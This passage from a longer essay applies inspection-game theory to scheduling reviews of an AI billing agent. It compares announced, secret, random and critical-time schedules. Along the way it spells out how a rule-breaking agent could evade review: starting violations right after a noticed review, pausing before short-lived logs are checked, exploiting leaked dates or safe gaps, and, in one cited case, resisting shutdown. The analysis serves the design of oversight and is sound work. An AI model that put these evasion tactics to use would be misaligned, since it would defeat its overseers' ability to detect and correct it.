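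This arithmetic assumes that each habit grows in proportion to its score, which is only roughly true of real training methods. Both the button and the toy policy are also far simpler than a deployed agent, so they show that drift towards late or well-placed reviews is possible, but not how strong it would be. Drift would also weaken the case for relying on deterrence, because an agent that has acquired a habit in training does not weigh *b* against *d* before following it. A larger penalty after deployment may therefore change nothing unless developers also train the agent on it.

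### What the defenders must assume

Defenders of agent-chosen timing can point out that an agent with the overseer's aims has no reason to evade review deliberately by choosing long intervals or flattering moments. In *The Oversight Game*, the shared payoff guarantees this, but the guarantee weakens when the aims diverge. If the two sides' expected total payoffs never differ by more than δ, the overseer can be sure she benefits from the agent's decision to act without asking only when the agent gains more than 2δ. With δ = 10, an agent that gains 25 by skipping a request must be helping her, but one that gains 15 could leave her up to 5 worse off. Overman and Bayati also cite work by Garber and colleagues in which private information leads even an aligned agent to resist being shut down. The engineer holds reviews partly to find out whether the agent shares her aims, so she cannot assume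 it does when deciding who should time them.

Another answer is that an agent that wants more freedom later might accept well-timed reviews now to earn trust. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) models a firm whose customers can't observe its investments in quality. The firm can pay at any time for a certificate that perfectly reveals its current quality. Its profits depend on its reputation, meaning the probability customers assign to its quality being high.

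Suppose the firm renews its certificate whenever its reputation falls to some level. Its reputation can fall only if customers believe it has stopped investing, and in equilibrium their beliefs are correct. So the firm neglects quality after each certificate, and high quality never lasts. Customers may also expect certificates so often that the fees consume everything the firm gains from being good. In the best equilibrium, certification depends instead on the time since the last certificate. An industry standard sets when the firm should certify again, and the firm maintains high quality indefinitely once it reaches it. If the interval is too long, newly certified firms neglect quality, and if it is too short, fees reduce the value of a good reputation. The standard must also discourage firms from certifying early.

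Reputation can therefore support good conduct in this model, but it works best when the firm gives up its freedom to choose when it is inspected. The model also assumes that the firm expects to stay in business and that quality changes slowly, so a firm cannot improve just for an inspection. The billing agent may not meet either condition. If the company replaces the agent with a newer one after twelve weeks, the agent may have nothing to gain from future trust, and it can pause a violation far faster than a hospital or factory can improve its quality.

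Defenders might also propose a penalty for late requests, because an agent with something to hide will put off its review. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) supports this premise. In its model, a sender who is either good or bad wants to look good at a deadline. At a random moment, the sender gets the chance to release information. After its release, the public examines it until the deadline. Early release is more credible but allows more scrutiny. Good senders release as soon as they can, while bad ones tend to release later or not at all. The researchers found support for this pattern in the timing of US presidential scandals and companies' first share offerings.

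However, lateness is only weak evidence in any single case. Some good senders get their chance late, and the public cannot tell them from bad senders who waited. Similarly, when the agent reports a half-finished data migration, the engineer cannot tell whether it has a good reason to delay the review or is stalling. A penalty large enough to discourage deliberate delay will also punish agents with good reasons, and may push them to hold a review while the ledger is in disarray.

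The model also differs from the billing case in how long scrutiny lasts, which affects how a penalty should be designed. In the model, scrutiny continues from release until the deadline, so a bad sender who starts early is exposed for longer. An interim review of the billing agent is over in a day, so penalising late dates would reward the agent for using all its reviews on the first morning, which would leave it unreviewed for twelve weeks.

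The engineer would have to penalise long intervals instead. Suppose she has two interim reviews and deducts *f* from the agent's payoff for each week by which an interval exceeds five weeks. A violation that lasts Δ weeks, with Δ above five, then brings the agent 10Δ − 50 − *f*(Δ − 5) = (10 − *f*)(Δ − 5). The agent loses only if *f* is more than 10, its weekly gain from a violation. To set this penalty, she would need to know the weekly gain as well as the ratio of that gain to the loss on detection, whereas she could set a cap of just under five weeks from the ratio alone.

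## The case for fixed and announced reviews

An overseer who sets the review dates herself still has to decide whether to tell the agent what they are. If violations leave lasting evidence and the agent notices each review as it happens, announced dates work exactly as well as secret ones, even though an agent that knows when the next review is due can plan around it.

Avenhaus and Krieger worked this out in their 2010 study for the European Commission. They call their model hybrid-sequential because the overseer fixes all her review dates before the deployment begins, while the agent decides at the outset, and again after each review, whether to start a violation or wait. The agent knows how many reviews there will be. It tries to maximize the detection delay, and the overseer tries to minimize it.

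### One interim review

Let the deployment last *T*, with one interim review at time *t*, a miss rate of β and a closing review that misses nothing. The agent has two plans to compare. If it starts at once, the interim review ends the violation at *t* with probability 1 − β, and otherwise the violation lasts until *T*. The expected delay is

(1 − β)*t* + β*T*.

If the agent waits until the interim review is over and then starts, only the closing review can find the violation, and the delay is

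*T* − *t*.

A later date lengthens the delay for an agent that starts at once and shortens it for one that waits. The overseer does best by choosing the date that makes the two equal, because moving it in either direction would improve one of the plans and the agent would choose that one. This gives

*t* = *T*(1 − β)/(2 − β), with an expected delay of *T*/(2 − β).

If the engineer's review of the billing agent misses nothing, the best date in the twelve weeks is the end of week 6, and the delay is six weeks. If her review misses half of all violations, the formula gives a less obvious date, the end of week 4, with an expected delay of eight weeks.

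The engineer schedules the interim review earlier because a high miss rate mostly benefits an agent that starts violating at once, which then has a good chance of getting past that review and continuing to the end. If she kept the review at week 6, a violation that started at once would go undetected for nine weeks on average, compared with six for one that started after the review. Reviewing earlier shortens the violations she catches at the interim review, but it gives more time to an agent that waits.

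### Why secrecy does not shorten the delay

Suppose the reviews miss nothing and the billing agent tosses a coin before it begins. On heads, it starts sending false invoices at once. On tails, it waits until it has noticed the interim review and starts then. If the review takes place at the end of week 2, the delay is two weeks on heads and ten on tails. If it takes place at the end of week 9, the delay is nine weeks on heads and three on tails. The average is six weeks whatever the date, so the engineer cannot reduce it by choosing the date at random and hiding it. If she instead announces a review at the end of week 6, the agent cannot make the delay longer than six weeks. With imperfect reviews, the agent needs a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 1/(2 − β), and the same argument gives an average delay of *T*/(2 − β).

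Avenhaus and Krieger note that the overseer can draw the review date at random, as long as the average date stays the same, but she gains nothing by it. The average time before the review is unchanged for an agent that starts misbehaving at once, and the average time left in the deployment is unchanged for an agent that waits until after the review.

Some random draws make things worse. In the model, the agent can start a violation only at the outset or right after a review, an assumption that Avenhaus and Krieger spell out in a 2011 article on false alarms. A real agent could start at any time. Suppose the engineer secretly tosses a coin to choose between a review at the end of week 2 and one at the end of week 10, which average to week 6. The agent can wait until the end of week 2 and then start whether or not the review has happened. The violation lasts ten weeks if the review has just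 happened and eight if it hasn't, since the review must then come at the end of week 10. The average is nine weeks instead of six. A date drawn evenly from the whole twelve weeks avoids this problem and gives an average of six whenever the agent starts. An announced date avoids it too, because an agent that starts partway through an interval only shortens its own violation.

Choosing the date at random does help when the engineer cannot use the best date. If she is available only at the end of week 4 or week 8, announcing either one gives the agent eight weeks. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between them and keeps the result secret, the average falls back to six weeks. The same pattern appeared in the 2010 study's models with a limited set of inspection dates, where a single fixed date was optimal only for particular miss rates.

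### Several reviews

With *k* interim reviews, the expected delay becomes

*T*/(*k* + 1 − *k*β).

The proof in the monograph by Avenhaus and Krieger extends the case of one review: the overseer sets the dates so that the agent expects the same delay whether it starts at the outset or after any of the reviews. The interim reviews are then equally spaced, each 1 − β times the expected delay after the one before. The interval before the closing review is the longest, and equals the expected delay itself. For the twelve-week deployment, the schedules look like this:

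| Interim reviews | Miss rate β | Reviews at the end of week | Expected delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 and 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 and 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3, 6 and 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 | 4.8 |

Two reviews that each miss half of all violations give the same delay as one that misses none. If one of 100 invoices is false and the engineer checks a random sample, her chance of finding it equals the share she checks. The formula then depends only on the total number of invoices she checks over all interim reviews, so checking 50 twice gives the same delay as checking 100 once. The 2010 study gives a similar example with the seals on casks of nuclear fuel. Inspectors could reach an expected delay of 2.25 quarters of a year by checking 78 of 100 seals on one visit or 39 on each of two.

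With more than one false item, smaller and more frequent reviews need less checking overall. In an example from the monograph, three of 100 items are false and the inspectorate wants an expected delay of 2.9 months within a year. It can check 40 items on each of four visits, or 18 on each of seven, which reduces the total from 160 to 126. Each additional item in a sample adds less to the chance of finding at least one of the three, so some of the effort spent on a large sample is wasted. The saving is worth three more visits only if the fixed cost of each visit is low enough.

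These figures are correct only if each review has an independent chance of finding the violation. An engineer who does two reviews may miss the same thing twice. If the false invoices she misses in week 3 always escape her again in week 6, an agent that starts at once can expect 7.5 weeks instead of six. Changing the method or the reviewer between dates would bring the results closer to the calculated figures.

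### How exact the dates have to be

The engineer needs at least two interim reviews to keep the expected delay below the billing agent's limit of five weeks. If both reviews are perfect, any two dates will deter the agent as long as every interval, including the last, is shorter than five weeks. If a data migration makes the end of week 4 awkward, she can move that review by a few days without giving the agent a reason to violate. Avenhaus and Krieger call such a range of deterring schedules the "cone of deterrence", a term they borrow from arms control research.

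The range narrows as the miss rate β rises. With two reviews, the expected delay reaches five weeks at β = 0.3, and no schedule then deters the agent. With a third review, this doesn't happen until β reaches about 0.53. So an engineer who doubts her reviews gains more by adding another or improving them than by adjusting the dates.

False alarms have less effect on review dates. If a review wrongly accuses a compliant agent, the agent loses something while the overseer sorts out the mistake. An agent that waits before violating goes through more reviews while innocent, so false alarms make waiting less attractive, and the overseer restores the balance by reviewing slightly earlier. Suppose 5% of reviews raise a false alarm, and each one loses the billing agent as much as it would gain from a week of violation. By the formulas in the 2011 article, both reviews then happen about eight hours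 earlier. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when they set dates.

Krieger and Avenhaus (2014), in *Inspections over Time*, found that the expected delay is the same whether an overseer fixes every review date at the start or chooses each one only after the previous review. A clean review gives her no information that would improve the rest of the plan, since the agent makes a new decision after each one. Krieger and Avenhaus conclude that the inspectorate may use whichever method is easier to organise and finance.

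### A recommendation to announce

The 2010 study concerned inspections of nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. One of its two main examples was a spent-fuel store at Lingen, Germany, where inspectors check the seals on the casks. Avenhaus and Krieger compared models in which the operator does or does not respond to inspections during the year, and in which inspectors can come at any time or only on certain dates. For inspectorates that could not agree on a model, they recommended, as a precaution, the one with the longest expected delay, which was the hybrid-sequential model with free choice of dates. Its solution is a schedule that the inspectorate can announce.

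They conceded that this was a surprising conclusion for a study of unannounced inspections. Their advice covered only countries with one such store, or so few that a single interim inspection was planned for all of them. They made no firm recommendation for Germany, where inspectors had to divide four inspections among 16 stores. They also warned that the best dates for the IAEA might differ from Euratom's, which would mean extra visits for the operator.

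The cautious reasoning also applies to an AI agent. Secret dates make it easier to catch an agent that cannot tell whether a review has happened, but the engineer may not know whether her agent can tell. It might see her queries in the database log, or a calendar entry marked "billing review". With one perfect review, an announced schedule limits the expected delay to six weeks, whatever the agent finds out. If she instead picks a secret date uniformly at random from the twelve weeks and the agent learns it in advance, the agent will start at once when the date is late and wait until after the review when it is early. The average delay is then nine weeks.

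### What a public schedule makes easier

When announced and secret dates give the same delay, practical considerations can decide between them. Inspectors have long liked the idea of random visits but found them awkward in practice. In their monograph, Avenhaus and Krieger cite work by Sanborn on how hard such visits are to carry out and how much they burden plant operators. A billing company has the same problem on a smaller scale. The engineer needs a free day, perhaps a tax specialist to help her, and a ledger that is not halfway through a migration. With fixed dates, she can arrange this weeks ahead, and the agent can plan its work so that a review interrupts as little as possible.

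A public schedule is easier to defend as fair than random dates. If a company runs the same agent for ten clients and reviews each deployment at the end of weeks 4 and 8, every client gets the same protection. With random dates, a review might catch one client's false invoices after a week and another's after ten weeks, and a low average delay wouldn't help the second client. A public schedule also lets the people responsible for each deployment see that nobody has singled them out.

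Outsiders need very little information to check that a public schedule was followed. A client or regulator who knows that a review was due at the end of week 4 only has to ask for the report. Under random timing, a week without a review could mean that the draw didn't call for one or that the engineer skipped it, so an outsider would have to verify the draw as well as the reviews. A published date makes it harder for the engineer to skip a review unnoticed, which makes her commitment more credible to the agent.

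### When announcing stops being free

In the model, announcing a review has no effect because the miss rate β is the same with or without notice. In practice, an agent that knows the date can prepare. If preparation raises β from zero to one half, the engineer can no longer deter the agent, and the delay with two reviews rises from four weeks to at least six, even if she adjusts her dates. Preparation does little for the agent if she announces the dates but not which invoices she will check, and works from records that the agent cannot edit.

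The result also depends on harm growing steadily with time. If harm grows faster than that, announced dates are better than random ones, because a few very long violations cause most of the harm. Suppose harm equals the square of the delay in weeks. A single review announced for week 6 limits harm to 36, while a secret date drawn evenly from the twelve weeks gives an average of 48. If harm levels off early, random dates are better.

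The extreme case is a violation that succeeds if it stays hidden for some critical time. In the 2010 study's example, that time is a quarter of a year, and the year's only inspection, which is perfect, comes at the end of one of the first three quarters. Evidence of the violation lasts, but finding it late has no value. An operator that knows the date can always succeed by starting in a quarter that nobody will inspect in time. If the inspectorate picks each of the three dates with equal probability and keeps its choice secret, it stops the violation one time in three.

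Evidence that disappears over time does the most damage to an announced schedule. The billing agent's access log keeps only seven days of entries, so the reviews announced for the end of weeks 4 and 8 and the closing review at the end of week 12 each cover only the week before. The agent can read customer files without permission in the other nine weeks and stop a week before each review, so that none of the three logs shows a violation. The formula would give a delay of four weeks, but the engineer would never discover the violation.

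The monograph models this situation as a contest between smugglers and customs officers on a strait. A boat needs only part of one night to cross, and a patrol the next night finds nothing. If customs announced which nights they would patrol, the smugglers would cross on others. The same holds in Dresher's game, which von Stengel extends to repeated violations. The inspected party sees every visit, as in the hybrid-sequential model, but the inspector must keep the next inspection uncertain whenever she has some left but too few to cover every remaining period. The agent's ability to notice reviews therefore isn't enough to make announced dates safe. The engineer also needs records that last longer than the interval between reviews. For a four-week schedule, extending the access log from seven days to 30 would provide them.

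## The case for unpredictable reviews

Keeping review dates secret helps the overseer detect violations sooner if the agent can't tell when a review has happened. It also gives the overseer a chance of catching violations whose evidence would fade before the next announced review.

### When the agent cannot see the reviews

Suppose the engineer does her interim review on a copy of the ledger, and the billing agent cannot tell whether she has done it yet. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) call such a review "silent" in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*. The agent must decide when to start sending false invoices without this information.

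This game grew out of work on machines that fail unnoticed, and Diamond (1982) solved it in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*. Each side does worse if the other can predict its timing. If the engineer always reviews at the end of week 6, the agent can get a delay of six weeks by starting on the first day or just after the review. If the agent always starts at the same time, the engineer can review a moment later and cut the delay to almost nothing.

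To see how she should draw the date, let *q*(*t*) be the probability density of a review at time *t*, so that the review falls in the next short interval d*t* with probability *q*(*t*)d*t*. An agent that delays its start by d*t* loses d*t* of violation. But if the review falls in that interval, the agent has just avoided it and can continue until the closing review, which gains it *T* − *t*. The loss and the expected gain are equal when

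*q*(*t*) = 1/(*T* − *t*).

With this density, the agent has no reason to prefer one starting time to another. But the engineer can't use it for the whole deployment, because her probabilities must add up to one. By time *t* they add up to ln(*T*/(*T* − *t*)), which reaches one when the time remaining is *T*/e, where e is about 2.718. In the twelve-week deployment, that happens after about 7.6 weeks. An agent that starts then can be sure the review is over, so its violation lasts for the remaining *T*/e, or 4.4 weeks. Every earlier start gives the same average length. If the agent starts at the end of week 4, for example, there is a 41% chance that the review has already happened and the violation will last eight weeks. Otherwise the review ends the violation after about two weeks on average.

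Neither side acts after 7.6 weeks. An agent that started a violation later would have less than 4.4 weeks before the closing review, and an engineer who reviewed later would only give existing violations more time. The agent's best plan is to start on the first day with probability 1/e, or 37%, and otherwise pick a random moment in the first 7.6 weeks, with later moments more likely. This guarantees it an average delay of 4.4 weeks, so no review plan can give the engineer a shorter average.

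A random number generator produces a number *u* between 0 and 1, and the engineer reviews at time *T*(1 − e^(−*u*)). A draw of 0.75 puts the review 6.3 weeks into the deployment. With two reviews, a single draw sets both dates, one in the first five weeks and the other between weeks 5.0 and 9.4. A draw of 0.75 then puts them at 3.9 and 8.7 weeks. The expected delay with this schedule is *T*/(e(e − 1)), or 2.6 weeks.

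| Interim reviews | Expected delay with announced dates (weeks) | Expected delay with secret dates and silent reviews (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The billing agent's limit is five weeks, so one silent review is enough to deter it, while the engineer would need two if they were announced. Diamond found that as the number of reviews *k* grows, the delay approaches *T*/(2*k* + 2/3), about half the delay with announced dates. This is because an agent that sees the reviews can start right after one and use the whole interval before the next, while one that can't see them starts about halfway through an interval on average.

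Missed violations reduce the benefit of secrecy. With one silent review and a miss rate of β, Avenhaus and Krieger give an expected delay of *T*/e^(1−β). If the engineer misses half of all violations, the expected delay is 7.3 weeks, not much better than the eight weeks she could get by announcing the date.

### How silent a review has to be

Rothenstein and Zamir also allowed for false alarms. In their model a false alarm does the agent no direct harm, but it reveals that the only interim review is over, and an agent that was waiting then starts at once. The same mathematics applies if the agent notices a review for some other reason, such as an unusual query in the database log. If it notices a clean review with probability α and the review misses nothing, their formula gives an expected delay of

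*T*[α + (1 − α)^((1+α)/α)]/(1 + α).

For the twelve-week deployment, this is about 4.4 weeks when α is near zero, five weeks when α is one half, and six weeks when α is one. So a single secret review stops deterring the billing agent once the agent has an even chance of noticing it. If the agent always notices, the result is the same as for an announced date.

These figures assume that she knows α and adjusts her draw to it. If she uses Diamond's draw believing that her reviews are silent, but the agent notices them, she does worse than if she had announced the dates. With one review, the agent can wait until it is over and then violate for 7.6 weeks on average. With two, it can work out the second date from the first and choose the longer of the two remaining intervals, which averages 5.3 weeks, whereas announcing both reviews would have limited it to four. Relying on secrecy is therefore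 risky for an engineer who is unsure what her agent can see, at least when the evidence lasts.

### Violations that leave fading evidence

The stronger case for unpredictable reviews involves evidence that disappears over time, such as the entries in the billing agent's seven-day access log. The important quantity is then the chance that a review happens while evidence remains. Let *w* be the length of this window, from the start of the violation until the last evidence of it is gone.

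Suppose the engineer reviews at a constant hazard rate λ. In practice, a program could decide every minute, with the same small probability each time, whether to start a review. The chance that no review happens in a short interval d*t* is 1 − λd*t*, and multiplying these chances over the whole window gives e^(−λ*w*). The probability of catching the violation is therefore

1 − e^(−λ*w*).

The chance of catching a short violation is small. If reviews happen once a day on average and a violation lasts an hour and leaves no trace, the engineer catches it about 4% of the time. She would need about 17 reviews a day for a 50% chance. A 4% chance can still deter the agent, but only if it loses more than 23 times as much from being caught as it gains from succeeding. Repeated violations are easier to catch. With one review a day on average, an agent that commits 17 separate one-hour violations has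 about an even chance of being caught at least once.

More frequent checks can take a lot of resources. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) considers devices that check their own software for malware that comes and goes between checks. ("TOCTOU" stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap that such malware exploits.) To be sure of catching it, a device must check often enough that even the briefest infection overlaps with a check. In the paper's toy example, this took almost 80% of the processor's time.

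Keeping evidence for longer is often easier than reviewing more often. If the engineer does an average of two random reviews in twelve weeks and the log keeps entries for seven days, she has a 15% chance of finding evidence of a brief unauthorised look at customer files. If the log keeps entries for 30 days, her chance rises to 51%. To get the same chance with the seven-day log, she would need an average of between eight and nine reviews in the twelve weeks.

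Unpredictable reviews can also limit violations they don't catch, because an agent that wants to avoid detection has to commit fewer of them. *POWERALERT* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) simulated ten days of randomly timed software checks against an intruder that sometimes suspended its activity to avoid discovery. The intruder had to stay inactive for longer or run a high risk of detection. When the checks were too infrequent, it could stay active at little risk.

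### Safe gaps

Reviews at random times can still leave the agent periods when it knows it is safe. Suppose the engineer does exactly one review a day, at a random moment. If the agent notices a review at 10 a.m., it knows that no other will come before midnight. The hazard rate is zero for the rest of the day, so the agent can commit a one-hour violation that afternoon without risk. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of a review in the next hour is the same 4% whether the last review ended a minute ago or three days ago.

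Research on patrols shows how much this kind of information can help an attacker. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) models a patroller who guards several locations from a central base. An attacker at one location can see when she is there and time an attack from the moment she leaves. When attacks are short and there are many locations, she is only a quarter as likely to interrupt an attack as she would be if the attacker couldn't see her. To remain unpredictable, she must also sometimes stay at her base when she could visit a location, and with many locations she does so about half the time.

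Being seen hurts the overseer only if seeing one visit helps the attacker predict the next. In Lin's (2019) *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, the attacker can watch patrollers pass for as long as it likes before it acts. Alpern and colleagues report that visibility does no harm in this setting when several patrollers follow a fixed route in one direction but start at varying times.

With a constant hazard rate, the timing of past visits doesn't help predict future ones. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this in a game where an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. Each loses points for every move to take control and cannot see when the other moves. In one version, the attacker learns the time of the defender's last move whenever it makes a move. If the defender moves at regular intervals, the attacker can move right after her and hold the system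 most of the time. If she moves at a constant hazard rate, the attacker does best by moving at regular intervals, without using what it has learned.

That protection makes the average wait for a review longer than it would be with evenly spaced reviews. When the attacker learns nothing during the game, regular moves with a secret random starting point do better than any other plan with independent random intervals and the same average rate. Similarly, if reviews are evenly spaced from a secret random starting point and the agent can't see them, the next review comes after half an interval on average. At a constant hazard rate, the average wait is a full average interval, because chance leaves some very long gaps and the agent is more likely to start in one of those.

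So a constant hazard rate is a poor choice when the evidence lasts. If the engineer averages two random reviews in the twelve weeks, an agent that starts making false invoices on the first day can expect to go undiscovered for 5.2 weeks, which is too long to deter it. With two announced reviews, it would be discovered after four weeks. She might therefore announce her reviews of the ledger and check the access log at random.

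A short pause after each review can be worthwhile. In experiments by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time after each move before returning to a constant hazard rate. A second move straight after the first is usually wasted, since the attacker has had little time to retake the system. For reviews, the pause should be much shorter than the window *w*. A one-day pause does little harm after a check of the seven-day access log. But for a one-hour violation that leaves no trace, even a half-hour pause would roughly halve the chance of catching an agent that starts right after a review.

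### Violations with a deadline

Secret dates also help against violations that only have to stay hidden for a critical time. Suppose the billing agent pays company money into a stranger's account, and the bank can reverse the payment only within a week. A review in week 8 could still find a week 3 payment in the ledger, but it would be too late to recover the money. Avenhaus and Krieger call such models critical-time games. The idea comes from nuclear inspections, where the critical time is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components.

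Suppose the engineer can review only at the end of a week. The closing review covers week 12, which leaves two interim reviews for the other eleven weeks. If she announces them, the agent makes the payment in one of the nine weeks they don't cover. If she picks two of the eleven weeks at random and her reviews are silent, she has a 2/11, or 18%, chance of catching a payment in time, whichever of those weeks it is made in. Each week must be equally likely to be reviewed, because otherwise the agent would choose the least likely one. Random reviews deter the agent only if its loss from detection is more than 4.5 times its gain from success.

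If the agent notices the reviews, it can hope that she uses both early, so she has to decide week by week. Suppose the agent gains 1 from an undetected payment and loses 1 from a detected one. By von Stengel's formulas, she should then review in week 1 with probability 11/67, or about 16%. If she does, the probability for week 2 falls to 1/11, because she has only one review left for ten weeks. The agent's expected gain is 0.67, compared with 0.64 if the reviews are silent. Visibility matters more over short periods. With two weeks and one review, it raises the expected gain from zero to 1/3.

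If an engineer doesn't know whether a violation has a deadline, it is safer to give each possible inspection time an equal probability. In the 2010 example, with one inspection at the end of one of the first three quarters, equal probabilities are best against a deadline, but Avenhaus and Krieger found that probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 minimise the expected delay. If only the delay matters, using equal probabilities raises the expected delay slightly, from 1.83 to 2 quarters. But if inspectors use the unequal probabilities when there is a deadline, the operator can start the violation at the beginning of the third quarter, and the chance of stopping it falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

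Avenhaus and Krieger reached a similar conclusion about deterrence. If the players value the best and worst outcomes the same in both games, an inspectorate that is unsure which game applies is safer using the critical-time plan. But they preferred to measure delay in practice, because the international community might take weeks or months to respond to a violation, and the deadline would have passed by then. Similarly, a review within the week helps the billing engineer only if she still has time to contact the bank.

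### Leaks, disruption and habits

A secret date can leak. If the engineer draws a single review date by Diamond's method and the agent reads it in her calendar before the deployment starts, the expected delay rises from 4.4 weeks to 8.1, which is longer than the six weeks expected with an announced date. With several reviews, one leaked date reveals the others, because the same random number determines them all.

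She can reduce this risk by not keeping a list of future dates. A constant hazard rate makes this possible because a program can make each draw at the last moment. If a system has to store the next date, it can hide that date. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a design for devices that check their own software at irregular intervals. The device computes each interval from a secret key and keeps its timer unreadable, so malware on the device cannot look up the next check. The rule for choosing dates does not need to be secret. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) assumes that the attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start, and the other calculations here make the same assumption about the agent.

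A secret key also makes random reviews easier to audit. Anyone who receives the key after the deployment can recompute when reviews were due and compare those times with the reports. An engineer who skipped a review could no longer claim that none was due.

Avenhaus and Krieger suggest limiting the disruption of unannounced reviews by moving each one to the nearest feasible time. This does little harm when the evidence lasts, because moving a review by two days adds at most two days to the delay. It is more dangerous when the evidence fades. If the engineer moves every review into office hours, the agent is safe from Friday evening to Monday morning. She can avoid this by collecting the evidence separately from examining it. A program that the agent can't control could copy the relevant records at random moments, day and night, and she could read the copies on Monday.

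An engineer's habits can also make supposedly random reviews predictable. With an average of one review a day at a constant hazard rate, about 37% of days have no review and 26% have two or more. An engineer who picked the times herself would probably space them more evenly, and an agent that noticed this could exploit the hours after each review, when another was less likely. Firms and officials have had similar opportunities when they could foresee a visit. Fawaz and colleagues therefore assume a random number generator that the attacker cannot predict. The engineer also has to follow the generator when a review seems pointless. If she regularly cancels reviews that fall within an hour of a clean one, the agent can again expect a period without review, which the constant hazard rate was meant to prevent.

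## When predictable reviews motivate better than random ones

The detection-delay models assume that the agent wants to break the rules, and estimate how long it can do so before a review catches it. The billing engineer wants that delay to be short, but she also wants the agent to take care over every invoice, with as few reviews as possible. Economists have worked out which review times give an agent a reason to work well throughout. Fixed dates work better in some of their models and random ones in others, depending on what a review reveals, what the agent stands to lose and whether the overseer can be trusted to carry out her plan.

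### When there are too few reviews

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding as an example. If a few police officers hide along a long road, drivers may decide that speeding is worth the risk everywhere, but if the police announce where they are, drivers at least slow down there.

Suppose the billing agent gains 10 from each week it skips its checks and loses 50 each time a review catches it. A review reveals only what the agent did that week, and the agent doesn't notice reviews. With two secret reviews in twelve weeks, it expects to lose 50 × 2/12, or 8.3, for each careless week. That is less than 10, so it is careless for all twelve. If the engineer announces the two weeks, it takes care in those and is careless in the other ten. With three secret reviews, the expected loss rises to 12.5, so the agent is careful in all twelve weeks. If the engineer announced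 those three weeks, it would be careful only in those.

The engineer can also announce part of her plan. With two reviews, she could name nine weeks and say that both reviews will fall within them, without saying which weeks she has chosen. The agent's expected loss in each of those weeks is 50 × 2/9, or 11.1, so it takes care in nine weeks instead of two. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, describes a real case. Before a holiday weekend, the California Highway Patrol named 250 miles of one interstate where it would look for drunk drivers.

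How much the engineer should announce depends on how tempting the violation is. If a careless week were worth 45 to the agent, only a near-certain review would deter it, and the engineer would have to announce exactly which two weeks will be reviewed. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools. Teachers tell young children, who find learning harder, which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of their exam. People who already want to do the work need little extra incentive, so a small chance of being checked on any part of it works better for them.

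A reviewer that announces its reviews can also prevent more violations but find fewer. In Lazear's tax example, an authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing which items it will audit, but it raises more money by keeping them secret and fining the people it catches.

### Reviews that inform and reviews that motivate

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, by Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), models repeated reviews and work with lasting effects, both of which Lazear's model leaves out. As in their model of certification, a firm's earnings depend on its reputation for quality. Effort makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. Each review reveals the firm's current quality to everyone, and the overseer commits in advance to a rule for when reviews happen.

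Suppose the billing agent's code is either sound or faulty. New tax rules and products arrive from time to time, and each may break the code or give the agent a chance to repair it. The code is more likely to be sound after a change if the agent works carefully. The more the company trusts the code, the more work it gives the agent. Let *s* be the rate at which changes arrive, *r* the rate at which the agent discounts future payoffs, *k* the cost of effort relative to the earnings from a perfect reputation, and *W* the wait until the next review.

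A little more effort now raises the chance of sound code at rate *s*. Sound code at the next review is worth 1/(*r* + *s*) more to the agent than faulty code. But that benefit comes only after a wait, and another change may wipe out today's work before then, so the agent multiplies it by e^(−(*r*+*s*)*W*). Effort therefore pays only if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(*r*+*s*)*W*) ≥ *k*(*r* + *s*)/*s*.

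If changes arrive once every four weeks on average, the agent doesn't discount and *k* is one half, today's work must always have at least an even chance of still showing at the next review. With fixed dates, reviews can therefore be at most 2.8 weeks apart. With a constant hazard rate, they can be up to four weeks apart on average, because the next event only has to be at least as likely to be a review as a change. Random timing therefore needs about 30% fewer reviews.

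Fixed dates need more reviews because they spread the incentive unevenly. The agent has about twice the incentive it needs just before a review, when its current work is almost certain to show, and barely enough just after one. Random reviews with a constant hazard rate keep the incentive at the required level throughout. Announced dates did as well as secret ones in the detection-delay models with lasting evidence and visible reviews, but in this model later changes can erase the effects of careless work.

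Varas and colleagues reach the opposite result when the overseer mainly wants information. Suppose careful work leaves the code sound after 80% of changes, and a review has just found it sound. The chance that it has become faulty is under 1% a day later, about 13% after four weeks, and 19% after twelve, close to its limit of 20%. Random timing sometimes produces a second review the next day, from which the engineer would learn almost nothing. If she doesn't have to worry about effort, she should wait until she is uncertain enough to justify another review, which happens a predictable time after the last one.

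When both purposes matter, the best policy may combine the two. After each review, the agent gets a quiet period with no reviews. At the end of it, the engineer reviews with some probability, and if she doesn't, she continues at a constant hazard rate. For the billing example, these policies all give the agent just enough incentive right after a review:

| Quiet period (weeks) | Chance of a review at its end | Average interval between reviews (weeks) |
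|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.0 |
| 1 | 28% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.4 |
| 2.8 | 100% | 2.8 |

A one-week quiet period hardly increases the number of reviews, and it prevents the least informative ones. An overseer with many agents can run the policy with two lists. The first holds recently reviewed agents, which nobody reviews during their quiet period. When an agent's quiet period ends, she either reviews it or moves it to the second list, from which she picks agents at random, regardless of how long they have been there.

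Fixed dates are best when reviews take few resources, because the engineer will do so many for information alone that the agent has enough incentive anyway. The case for random timing is stronger when reviews take a lot of resources or the work takes the agent a lot of effort.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

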